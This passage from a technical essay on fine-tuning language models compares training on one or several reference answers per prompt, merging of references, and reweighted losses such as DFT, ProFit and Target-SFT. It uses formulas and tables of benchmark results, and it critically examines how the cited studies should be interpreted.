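With about eight of the RL model's solutions per problem, SFT matched RL. SFT's lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that it did better, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and Hou and colleagues ran each kind of training only once. On mathematics itself, one solution per problem was enough for SFT to match RL, with an average of 51.3 across five tests compared with 50.9 for RL.

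The SFT runs on the larger datasets also had more than nine times as much training, because those datasets had about 138,000 solutions and the RL model's smaller dataset had about 14,500. To control for this, Hou and colleagues kept only one, two or four of the eight solutions to each problem and repeated them for eight, four or two epochs. The amount of training then matched one pass over all eight, but the scores on other subjects were lower. This is the most direct comparison of one answer with several, because only the number of different solutions to each problem changed.

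The result seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that eight passes over 2,500 solutions beat one pass over 20,000. One possible reason is that their solutions came from a larger model that reasons at great length, and a smaller model might need several passes to learn to write that way. In the later study, the solutions came from an RL model that started from the same base model that SFT trained, so they were probably close to what the base model would have written anyway. One pass may have been enough to learn their style, with little to gain from more.

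The source of the solutions mattered about as much as their number. One solution per problem from the RL model gave better results than eight from Qwen3-14B. But SFT matched RL partly because it used solutions from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

Most of the solutions in the larger datasets were also wrong. Hou and colleagues first used only the correct ones, about 39,600 solutions, or roughly four for each of the 10,000 problems that the model had solved during RL. SFT on these nearly matched RL. They then added about 98,600 solutions with wrong final answers, and the score on other subjects rose again. They suggest that wrong solutions often contain useful steps. This second gain did not come from learning the meaning that correct answers share.

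Some of the improvement from extra solutions may also come from the model learning to finish its answers in the expected form. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of its responses. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, MMLU-Pro+, account for about three quarters of the gap between RL and SFT on one solution from the RL model. On the other ten tests, RL averages 44.7 and SFT averages 43.2.

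Hou and colleagues offer a different explanation, that larger datasets contain more of the rarely used solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and ended up with 138, including parity arguments and generating functions. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. By that definition, coverage would grow with dataset size even if each method's share of the solutions stayed the same.

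In a second, more informative experiment, Hou and colleagues trained one model on solutions that used only the more common methods and another on the full range. The first model gave 40 correct MMLU-Pro responses that used a rare method, and the second gave 108. So the model seems to learn rare methods from mathematics problems and use them elsewhere. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. If the counts cover the whole test, the extra 68 correct responses amount to about half a percentage point, so rare methods can explain only a small part of the gains.

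The mathematical argument also doesn't directly explain why eight solutions worked better than one. The proof covers a simplified one-layer model, in which SFT handles a new problem well if the method that problem needs makes up a large enough share of the training solutions, and can fail if the share is tiny. But drawing more solutions at random doesn't change a method's expected share.

### Merging several answers into one

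If several people each give part of a good answer, a developer can combine the parts instead of training on each answer separately. Chitale and colleagues tested this on peer reviews of research papers and on image captions. They chose these tasks because valid answers to the same prompt overlap but contain different information.

To measure how much the answers differ, they used an embedding model to turn each reference into a vector that represents its meaning. They then built a table of the similarities between all $n$ references for a prompt, divided it by $n$ and found its eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$. The von Neumann entropy is

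$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

The entropy is zero if all the references have identical vectors, and it grows as they become less alike. Chitale and colleagues divided this entropy by that of the same number of texts drawn at random from the task. For two references with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the entropy is 0.29. If two random texts from the task have a similarity of 0.4, their entropy is 0.88, so the score for the two references is about 0.32.

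| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.15 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.35 |
| Peer review | 0.61 |
| Image captioning | 0.62 |
| Story writing | 0.90 |
| Dialogue | 0.92 |

Replies to the same line of dialogue differ almost as much as replies to unrelated lines (0.92). Peer reviews fall between the extremes. One reviewer might object to a small test set and another to a missing comparison, and both can be right. A merged review would contain both objections, state any shared points once and add nothing new. Where reviewers contradict each other, it would keep the claim with the most support.

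Chitale and colleagues used an existing language model to merge the reviews of each of 36,537 papers, and another to merge the five captions of each of 31,014 photographs. For the reviews, they then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training to three versions fine-tuned on either the most confident reviewer's text, every review as a separate reference, or the merged reviews. They made a similar comparison for the captions using Molmo-7B-O, a model that accepts images.

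Thirty machine-learning researchers ranked the four models' reviews of 50 papers from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by how well they covered the points reviewers had raised. The model trained on merged reviews had an average rank of 1.70, while the other three averaged between 2.51 and 2.98. The researchers preferred it in between 63.5% and 74.0% of head-to-head comparisons. Five people ranked captions for 50 images by overall quality. The model trained on merged captions had an average rank of 1.87, compared with 2.64 to 2.82 for the alternatives. The rankers agreed fairly well, with agreement scores of 0.61 for reviews and 0.49 for captions, where 1 is complete agreement.

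The model trained on separate references did worse even though it was trained on about four times as many references for reviews and five times as many for captions, so less training can't explain the difference. Length may explain some of it, because merged reviews are longer than individual ones, and a longer review has more room to cover a reviewer's points. A comparison of the words in the generated and original reviews fits this explanation.

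| Training for reviews | Share of the original's words covered | Share of generated words found in the original | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 46.9% | 41.2 |
| One original review | 40.2% | 45.4% | 39.1 |
| Every review separately | 39.1% | 47.8% | 39.7 |
| Merged review | 50.3% | 37.0% | 40.4 |

The model trained on merged reviews covered more of each original, but a smaller share of its own words matched. The lower match may not be a fault, since the extra words may make points that a different reviewer raised. The differences in the combined score are small, and the model without further training comes first. Chitale and colleagues regard greater length as a natural result of better coverage. That is reasonable if the aim is a complete review, but it makes the human ranking for coverage less surprising. The caption ranking is less open to this objection because it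 was based on accuracy and naturalness.

The merged references also differed from the originals in style, because a language model had rewritten them. Training another model on single reviews rewritten in the same way would show how much of the benefit came from the rewriting.

Training on one merged review per prompt worked better than training on several reviews per prompt. For this kind of task, an ordinary single reference seems to fall short because it leaves out information, which a more complete reference can supply. Merging would not help with the train prompt, because combining "It arrives at 15:45." with "At 15:45." adds no information.

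### When a second answer is worth having

For a developer who wants the model to match the distribution of valid answers, a second answer per prompt reduces the variance only if $V_{y|x}/V_x$ is greater than $2c_a/c_p$, according to the cost rule by Amin and colleagues. To meet this condition, a prompt would have to cost at least 1.8 times as much as an answer on CodeContests, 2.7 times as much on Gold, about 15 times on UltraFeedback and about 16 times on Nectar. Amin and colleagues suggest estimating $V_{y|x}/V_x$ from 50 to 100 prompts with 8 to 16 answers each, which is cheap if a model writes the answers.

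The content of the extra answers affects accuracy more than the variation in their loss does. A second solution to a mathematics problem can show the model another way to solve it, and experiments by Hou and colleagues suggest that this helps with other subjects even when the amount of training stays the same. On the train prompt, a solution that adds an hour and then 35 minutes might help a model that has only seen 95 minutes added in one step, but a fourth way of writing "15:45" probably wouldn't. The experiments also suggest that extra solutions work better when they come from a model close to the one being trained, since eight from a less suitable source helped less than one from a better source.

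Merging answers is likely to work better than training on each one separately when they contain different parts of the same information, as peer reviews do. If the answers are true alternatives, such as two endings to a story or two algorithms for the same task, it makes more sense to keep them separate, because a merged version would be incoherent.

Money is better spent on new prompts than on extra answers to existing ones when the model must handle situations that the training data doesn't cover. Lin and colleagues fixed most failures on renamed Sokoban moves by varying the prompts, with one answer to each.

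## Changing the loss while keeping one answer

A model can be trained on one reference answer per prompt without being pushed as hard to copy its wording if the loss gives some tokens less weight. Dynamic Fine-Tuning and ProFit reduce the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. They beat ordinary SFT by wide margins with several Qwen models, but ProFit gained almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8B, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning has both raised and lowered that model's scores. When the answer is new to the model, this kind of loss can stop it from learning anything. Another approach keeps the loss unchanged and rewrites the reference answer to explain how to apply a rule.

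### SFT as reinforcement learning with an extra weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) by writing the SFT update in the form of an RL update. The RL update for a sampled answer $y$ is the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ multiplied by the reward. SFT doesn't sample, but its gradient for a reference answer $y^*$ equals an average over samples:

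$$-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[y = y^*] \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ acts as the reward, which is 1 if the sample reproduces the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, so "At 15:45." gets 0. The fraction in front is an extra weight that ordinary RL doesn't have. The base model in the earlier example gave "It arrives at 15:45." a probability of about 5%, so the weight is about 20.

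Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalisation. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues interpret SFT the same way and also blame the weight for a collapse in entropy. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish the harm. A weight of 20 on an answer the model samples one time in 20 averages out to 1, and SFT never draws the samples that would make that average noisy. The gradient on a reference token's score also never exceeds 1 in size, however unlikely the token. The derivation does show that RL with this reward would learn slowly from an answer the model rarely writes, whereas SFT learns from it at full strength, which is a fault only if the answer isn't worth learning.

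DFT removes the weight by multiplying the loss by the probability. For one token, the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\text{sg}(p_r)\,\log p_r$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of the reference token and $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient on the reference token's score changes from $-(1 - p_r)$ to $-p_r(1 - p_r)$.

The derivation concerns whole answers, but DFT applies the correction to each token separately. Wu and colleagues made this change for numerical stability, because the probability of a long answer is so close to zero that multiplying by it leaves almost no training signal. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five mathematics tests before fine-tuning, 15.8% after training with the whole-answer weight and 31.6% with the token weights. A third version, which used the geometric mean of the token probabilities,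 reached 17.2%. The improvement therefore depends on treating likely and unlikely tokens differently within an answer, and the comparison with RL doesn't by itself justify doing that.

### Leaving out unlikely tokens

ProFit, which Liu and colleagues based on their analysis of core and trivial tokens, counts a token toward the loss only if the model currently gives it a probability above a threshold. The probabilities come from the model as it trains, so a token that starts below the threshold can enter the loss later.

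The table shows the gradient on the reference token's score for two tokens of "It arrives at 15:45."

| Token | Probability | SFT | DFT | ProFit, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

SFT pushes eight times as hard on the opening as on the minutes, DFT pushes less than twice as hard, and ProFit pushes only on the minutes. The threshold of 0.5 is illustrative. Liu and colleagues used 0.1 in some experiments, and at that threshold ProFit would train on "It" at full strength.

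Neither method teaches the model that other wordings are acceptable. DFT still lowers the score of "The", though with a gradient of +0.10 instead of +0.50. Over many prompts, it can narrow the model's wording more than SFT does. Suppose the references in a dataset open with "It" half the time, "The" 30% of the time and "At" 20% of the time. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model uses the same mix. DFT has the same gradient as a loss of $1 - p_r$, which is lowest when the average probability of the reference token is highest. Matching the mix gives an average of 0.38, but always opening with "It" gives 0.50.

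Wu and colleagues' results on their training set fit this calculation. SFT mostly raised the probabilities of unlikely tokens, while DFT raised some tokens' probabilities and lowered others, leaving more of them near 0 or 1. The least likely tokens were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". They take this as a sign that a model learns better when it doesn't try to fit grammatical words. But such words are common in all text, so a better test would compare their share of the unlikely tokens with their share of all tokens.

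### Gains that depend on the model

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems from NuminaMath, each with one solution. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
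| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT did better than SFT with every model. It also helped with programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% on HumanEval, a standard test, before fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

Liu and colleagues compared all three methods on much less data. They trained each model for one epoch on 2,000 general instructions, chosen because a reward model scored their answers highly. They then averaged the results across GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME24 and IFEval.

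| Model | Before | SFT | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.67 | 28.51 | 30.20 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.92 | 41.39 | 50.30 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.08 | 51.20 | 56.38 | 58.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.07 | 28.03 | 27.10 | 28.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.07 | 26.70 | 22.38 | 27.04 |

ProFit beat SFT by 3.0 to 10.9 points with the Qwen3 models, but by only 0.5 points with OLMo-2-7B and 0.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. Training used each answer once, so memorisation from repeated passes can't explain why SFT did worse.

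Most of ProFit's lead over SFT on Qwen3-4B-Base comes from avoiding drops in accuracy that SFT caused. SFT cut accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5% to 55.4%, while ProFit raised it to 87.6%. This difference and a similar one on IFEval make up about nine tenths of the lead. Yet the same SFT model improved from 57.7% to 74.8% on MATH-500, whose problems are harder than the grade-school ones in GSM8K. The model therefore probably kept its ability to reason, and its fall on GSM8K may come largely from the form of its answers.

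The advantage shrank further on models that had already been instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 54.7 before further training, 52.9 after SFT and 54.9 after ProFit. For the 3-billion-parameter version, all three methods lowered the average. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT scored slightly higher than ProFit (70.9 against 70.0) on a separate group of tests that included commonsense, programming and history.

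With Llama-3.1-8B, DFT scored 4.7 points above SFT in the first set of experiments but 4.3 points below it in the second. About two thirds of that shortfall comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the DFT model scored 8.4%, close to the base model's 8.7% and far below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. If the tokens that mark a final answer were unlikely at first, DFT would have given them little weight, and one pass over 2,000 examples may not have been enough for the model to learn them.

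### When the model is confidently wrong

Both methods use the model's own probabilities to set how much each reference token counts in training. Suppose that after "It arrives at 15:" the model gives "55" a probability of 0.9 and the correct "45" only 0.1. DFT cuts the gradient on "45" from −0.90 to −0.09, the same as it would be if the model already gave "45" a probability of 0.9. ProFit with a threshold of 0.5 leaves "45" out of the loss, so the model keeps its mistake unless training on other examples corrects it.

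DFT failed in this way when Wu and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. Accuracy was 31.2% before training, 36.6% after SFT and 30.1% after DFT. They recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied when a model's existing beliefs are reliable enough for this kind of training. They use a family of losses with one setting, $\alpha$:

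$$f_\alpha(p_r) = \frac{1 - p_r^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The size of the gradient on the reference token's score is $p_r^\alpha(1 - p_r)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. When $\alpha$ is 1, the loss is $1 - p_r$, which has the same gradient as DFT. Larger values reduce the weight of unlikely tokens further. With $\alpha$ at 10, the gradient for "It" would be less than one millionth.

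They compared $\alpha = 1$ with the ordinary loss on three kinds of task. They used the average probability a model gave to the reference tokens before training as a rough guide to how much it had already learned. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Average probability before SFT | Ordinary loss | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
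| Puzzles with letters drawn in text characters | about 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The puzzles gave a clearer result with Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 35.2% of them after training with the ordinary loss and none with $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$, its wrong answers also moved further from the right ones. On a measure of string similarity, it scored 45 before training, 82 with the ordinary loss and 10 with $\alpha = 1$.

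These tasks differ in more than familiarity; a puzzle with one correct answer, for instance, has few replaceable words. Comparisons that keep the task fixed and change the size of the model are therefore more useful. On mathematics, the advantage of $\alpha = 1$ grew as Qwen2.5 models went from 3 to 32 billion parameters. On general instructions, a judge preferred answers from the model trained with the ordinary loss at 3 billion parameters, but from the one trained with $\alpha = 1$ at 14 billion. The pattern also fits ProFit's results, in which the Qwen3 models mostly started out stronger than Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, although Qwen3-0.6B-Base started out weakest and still gained 3 points.

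Li and colleagues suggest that developers measure the average probability on their own data before choosing a loss, but warn that the average can mislead when a model is confidently wrong. In the train example, if the model gives six of the seven tokens in "It arrives at 15:45." a probability of 0.9 each and "45" a probability of 0.1, the average is 0.79. That is higher than the 0.76 for mathematics, although the model would tell the traveller the wrong time.

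### Telling a replaceable word from a mistake

"It" and a wrongly rejected "45" can have similarly low probabilities, but at the start of the sentence the model spreads its probability over several openings, while after "15:" it puts nearly all of it on "55". *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a method called RankTuner, which sorts the possible tokens from most to least likely and compares the reference token's rank with the average rank of a token sampled from the model. A reference token far down this list is a bad sign only where the model normally concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

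In the example, "It" is the third most likely opening, and the average rank is 1.8. The rejected "45" ranks second, but the average rank at its position is only 1.1. From these ranks, RankTuner's formula gives "It" a weight of 1.13 and "45" a weight of 1.23. If the model had ranked "45" first with a probability of 0.9, its weight would be 0.96. The order of the weights is sensible, but the differences are small, and the weight for "It" is still above 1.

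Yu and colleagues also inserted meaningless tokens into training answers and measured what share of them ended up among the 10% of tokens with the most weight. The share was 26% for RankTuner, 40% for a method based only on probability and 55% for one based only on entropy. Random weights would give 10%, so RankTuner overweights noise less than the other two methods but still does so.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the same problem in terms of what each loss asks the model to predict. Any loss on a token is equivalent, for one update, to training toward a target $Q$, which assigns a share to each possible token. They write it as

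$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_r + (1 - \gamma)\,\tilde\pi$$

Here $\delta_r$ puts all the probability on the reference token, $\gamma$ is the weight on $\delta_r$, and $\tilde\pi$ is the distribution that divides the remaining weight among all tokens. SFT sets $\gamma$ to 1. DFT sets it to the reference token's probability and divides the rest according to the model's current predictions. ProFit does the same, but with $\gamma$ at either 0 or 1.

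| Token | Current probability | SFT target | DFT target | ProFit target, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It (reference) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| At | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

DFT's target, which looks like a reasonable mix of openings, moves as the model changes. Once the probability of "It" reaches 0.36, its next target is 0.59, and repeated training on this one answer still raises it to 1.

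Both methods give the confidently wrong model a poor target. DFT's target puts 0.19 on "45" and leaves 0.81 on "55", while ProFit's leaves 0.90 on "55". Xie and colleagues argue that such a target can't distinguish a doubtful reference from something that SFT is supposed to teach. Their method, Target-SFT, keeps DFT's value of $\gamma$ but divides the remainder using a blend of the model's predictions and a teacher model's. If the teacher gave "45" a probability of 0.99 and "55" 0.01, an equal blend would raise the target for "45" to about 0.79.

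Xie and colleagues report that Target-SFT did best in all ten combinations of dataset and model they tested. But besides the single reference, the method needs a teacher to supply other plausible tokens at every position, which resembles adding references one token at a time. If the teacher were wrong about the time, the model would also learn that mistake.

### Whether the gains come from wording

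DFT and ProFit can also improve a model by making it more consistent in choices it already favoured, so their better scores don't prove that wording held SFT back. Wu and colleagues tested their models by sampling at a temperature of 1.0, which draws tokens exactly according to the model's probabilities, including the occasional bad one. If a model picks a token that ruins its solution 0.5% of the time, it will avoid such tokens throughout a 300-token solution in only 22% of attempts. If the rate falls to 0.1%, it will avoid them in 74% of attempts, even if it is no better at mathematics.

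One of their experiments favours this explanation. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 problems four times each, then trained it on its own roughly 140,000 correct solutions.

| Training solutions | Ordinary loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, one per problem | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 24.0% | 35.4% |

DFT added 11.5 points when the model wrote the solutions itself, nearly as much as the 13.6 it added with NuminaMath. This suggests that DFT doesn't work mainly by ignoring an outside author's phrasing, because it should then have helped much less with the model's own solutions.

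Li and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same model only on the 10% of tokens it already predicted best. All three losses they tried gave their best results this way, well above ordinary SFT on every token. The model had very little to learn from those tokens, so training probably strengthened existing behaviour more than it taught new reasoning. On mathematics, training with $\alpha = 1$ produced a better model than the ordinary loss did, and that model also fitted its reference answers more closely, as measured by the average probability of the reference tokens.

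Consistency can't account for all of DFT's advantage over SFT. Liu and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which reduces bad draws for every model. Under those conditions, the advantage disappeared with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B but remained with the Qwen3 models. Testing with greedy decoding would show how much of the advantage remains without sampling.

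Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training only on tokens below the probability threshold, and offer the results as evidence for the role of wording. These models did worse than models trained with SFT at every threshold tried, and they stayed below 30% on IFEval, compared with about 50% for ProFit. But this would probably happen even if every unlikely token were an essential fact, because training only on such tokens raises the probability of rare choices and never reinforces common ones, which would disrupt a model's writing.

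### Teaching the rule instead of the solution

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, keep the ordinary loss and change what the reference contains. They argue that SFT on worked solutions leaves the model to infer a rule from examples, and that the model often learns to associate a theorem with certain words. In one test, they varied one angle of a triangle and asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied. Adding the phrase "right angle" to the question made the models lean toward "yes" even when the angle wasn't 90 degrees. In another test, models assigned a right angle to the wrong lines in a drawing of a circle and its tangent, and SFT on solutions made this worse.

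Their method, Theorem-SFT, trains on descriptions of rules. Each entry gives the conditions under which a theorem holds, with counterexamples, followed by the role of each object in a problem and how to reach the conclusion. In an entry for the train question, the rule might need a departure time and a duration, and the answer would be their sum. The counterexample could be a destination whose clocks are an hour ahead. Each entry in a second set combines two to five theorems into a chain and includes a check that each conclusion satisfies the next theorem's conditions.

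Peng and colleagues extracted about 6,400 rules from the training problems of MATH and 3,800 from those of GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They also built more than 8,000 chains, trained models on this text with LoRA, and tested them on unseen problems. The first three rows of the table are for MATH-500 and the others are for GeoQA.

| Model | Before | SFT on solutions | Theorem-SFT |
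|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.0% | 34.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5% | 38.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.2% | 31.9% | 35.7% |

Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave similar results on MATH-500 and better ones on GeoQA. The paper's headline gain of 20.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from this version, which scored 69.7%. The GeoQA result is striking because the training text contained no pictures. Gains were only 1 to 2 points on GSM1K, a basic arithmetic test that requires few theorems.

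The main control is that both kinds of training data came from the same problems, so Theorem-SFT used no extra problems. But its entries may contain information missing from the solutions, because a solution can use a theorem without stating its conditions, and a person or model has to add them when writing the entry. Part of the gap between the methods also comes from SFT on the solutions making the model worse. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SFT lowered the original model's MATH-500 score by 7.2 points and Theorem-SFT raised it by 8.8, which gives a gap of 16 points. Training on the same rules without the counterexamples, or on plain textbook statements of them, would show which part of the format matters.

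A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model applied a rule properly, either. In one example that Peng and colleagues present as a success, the model expands $(2x - 10)^3$ and writes $400x$ instead of $600x$. It then produces the right factors, which don't follow from the equation it wrote. The questions about angles are a more direct test, because a model can answer them correctly only by checking the theorem's conditions.

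Even so, Theorem-SFT is useful evidence about the effect of the number of reference answers. It trains on fixed reference text with the ordinary loss, which penalises every other way of stating a theorem just as it penalises "At 15:45." Both Llama models improved under that loss when the text described rules, and got worse when the text contained solutions to the problems those rules came from.
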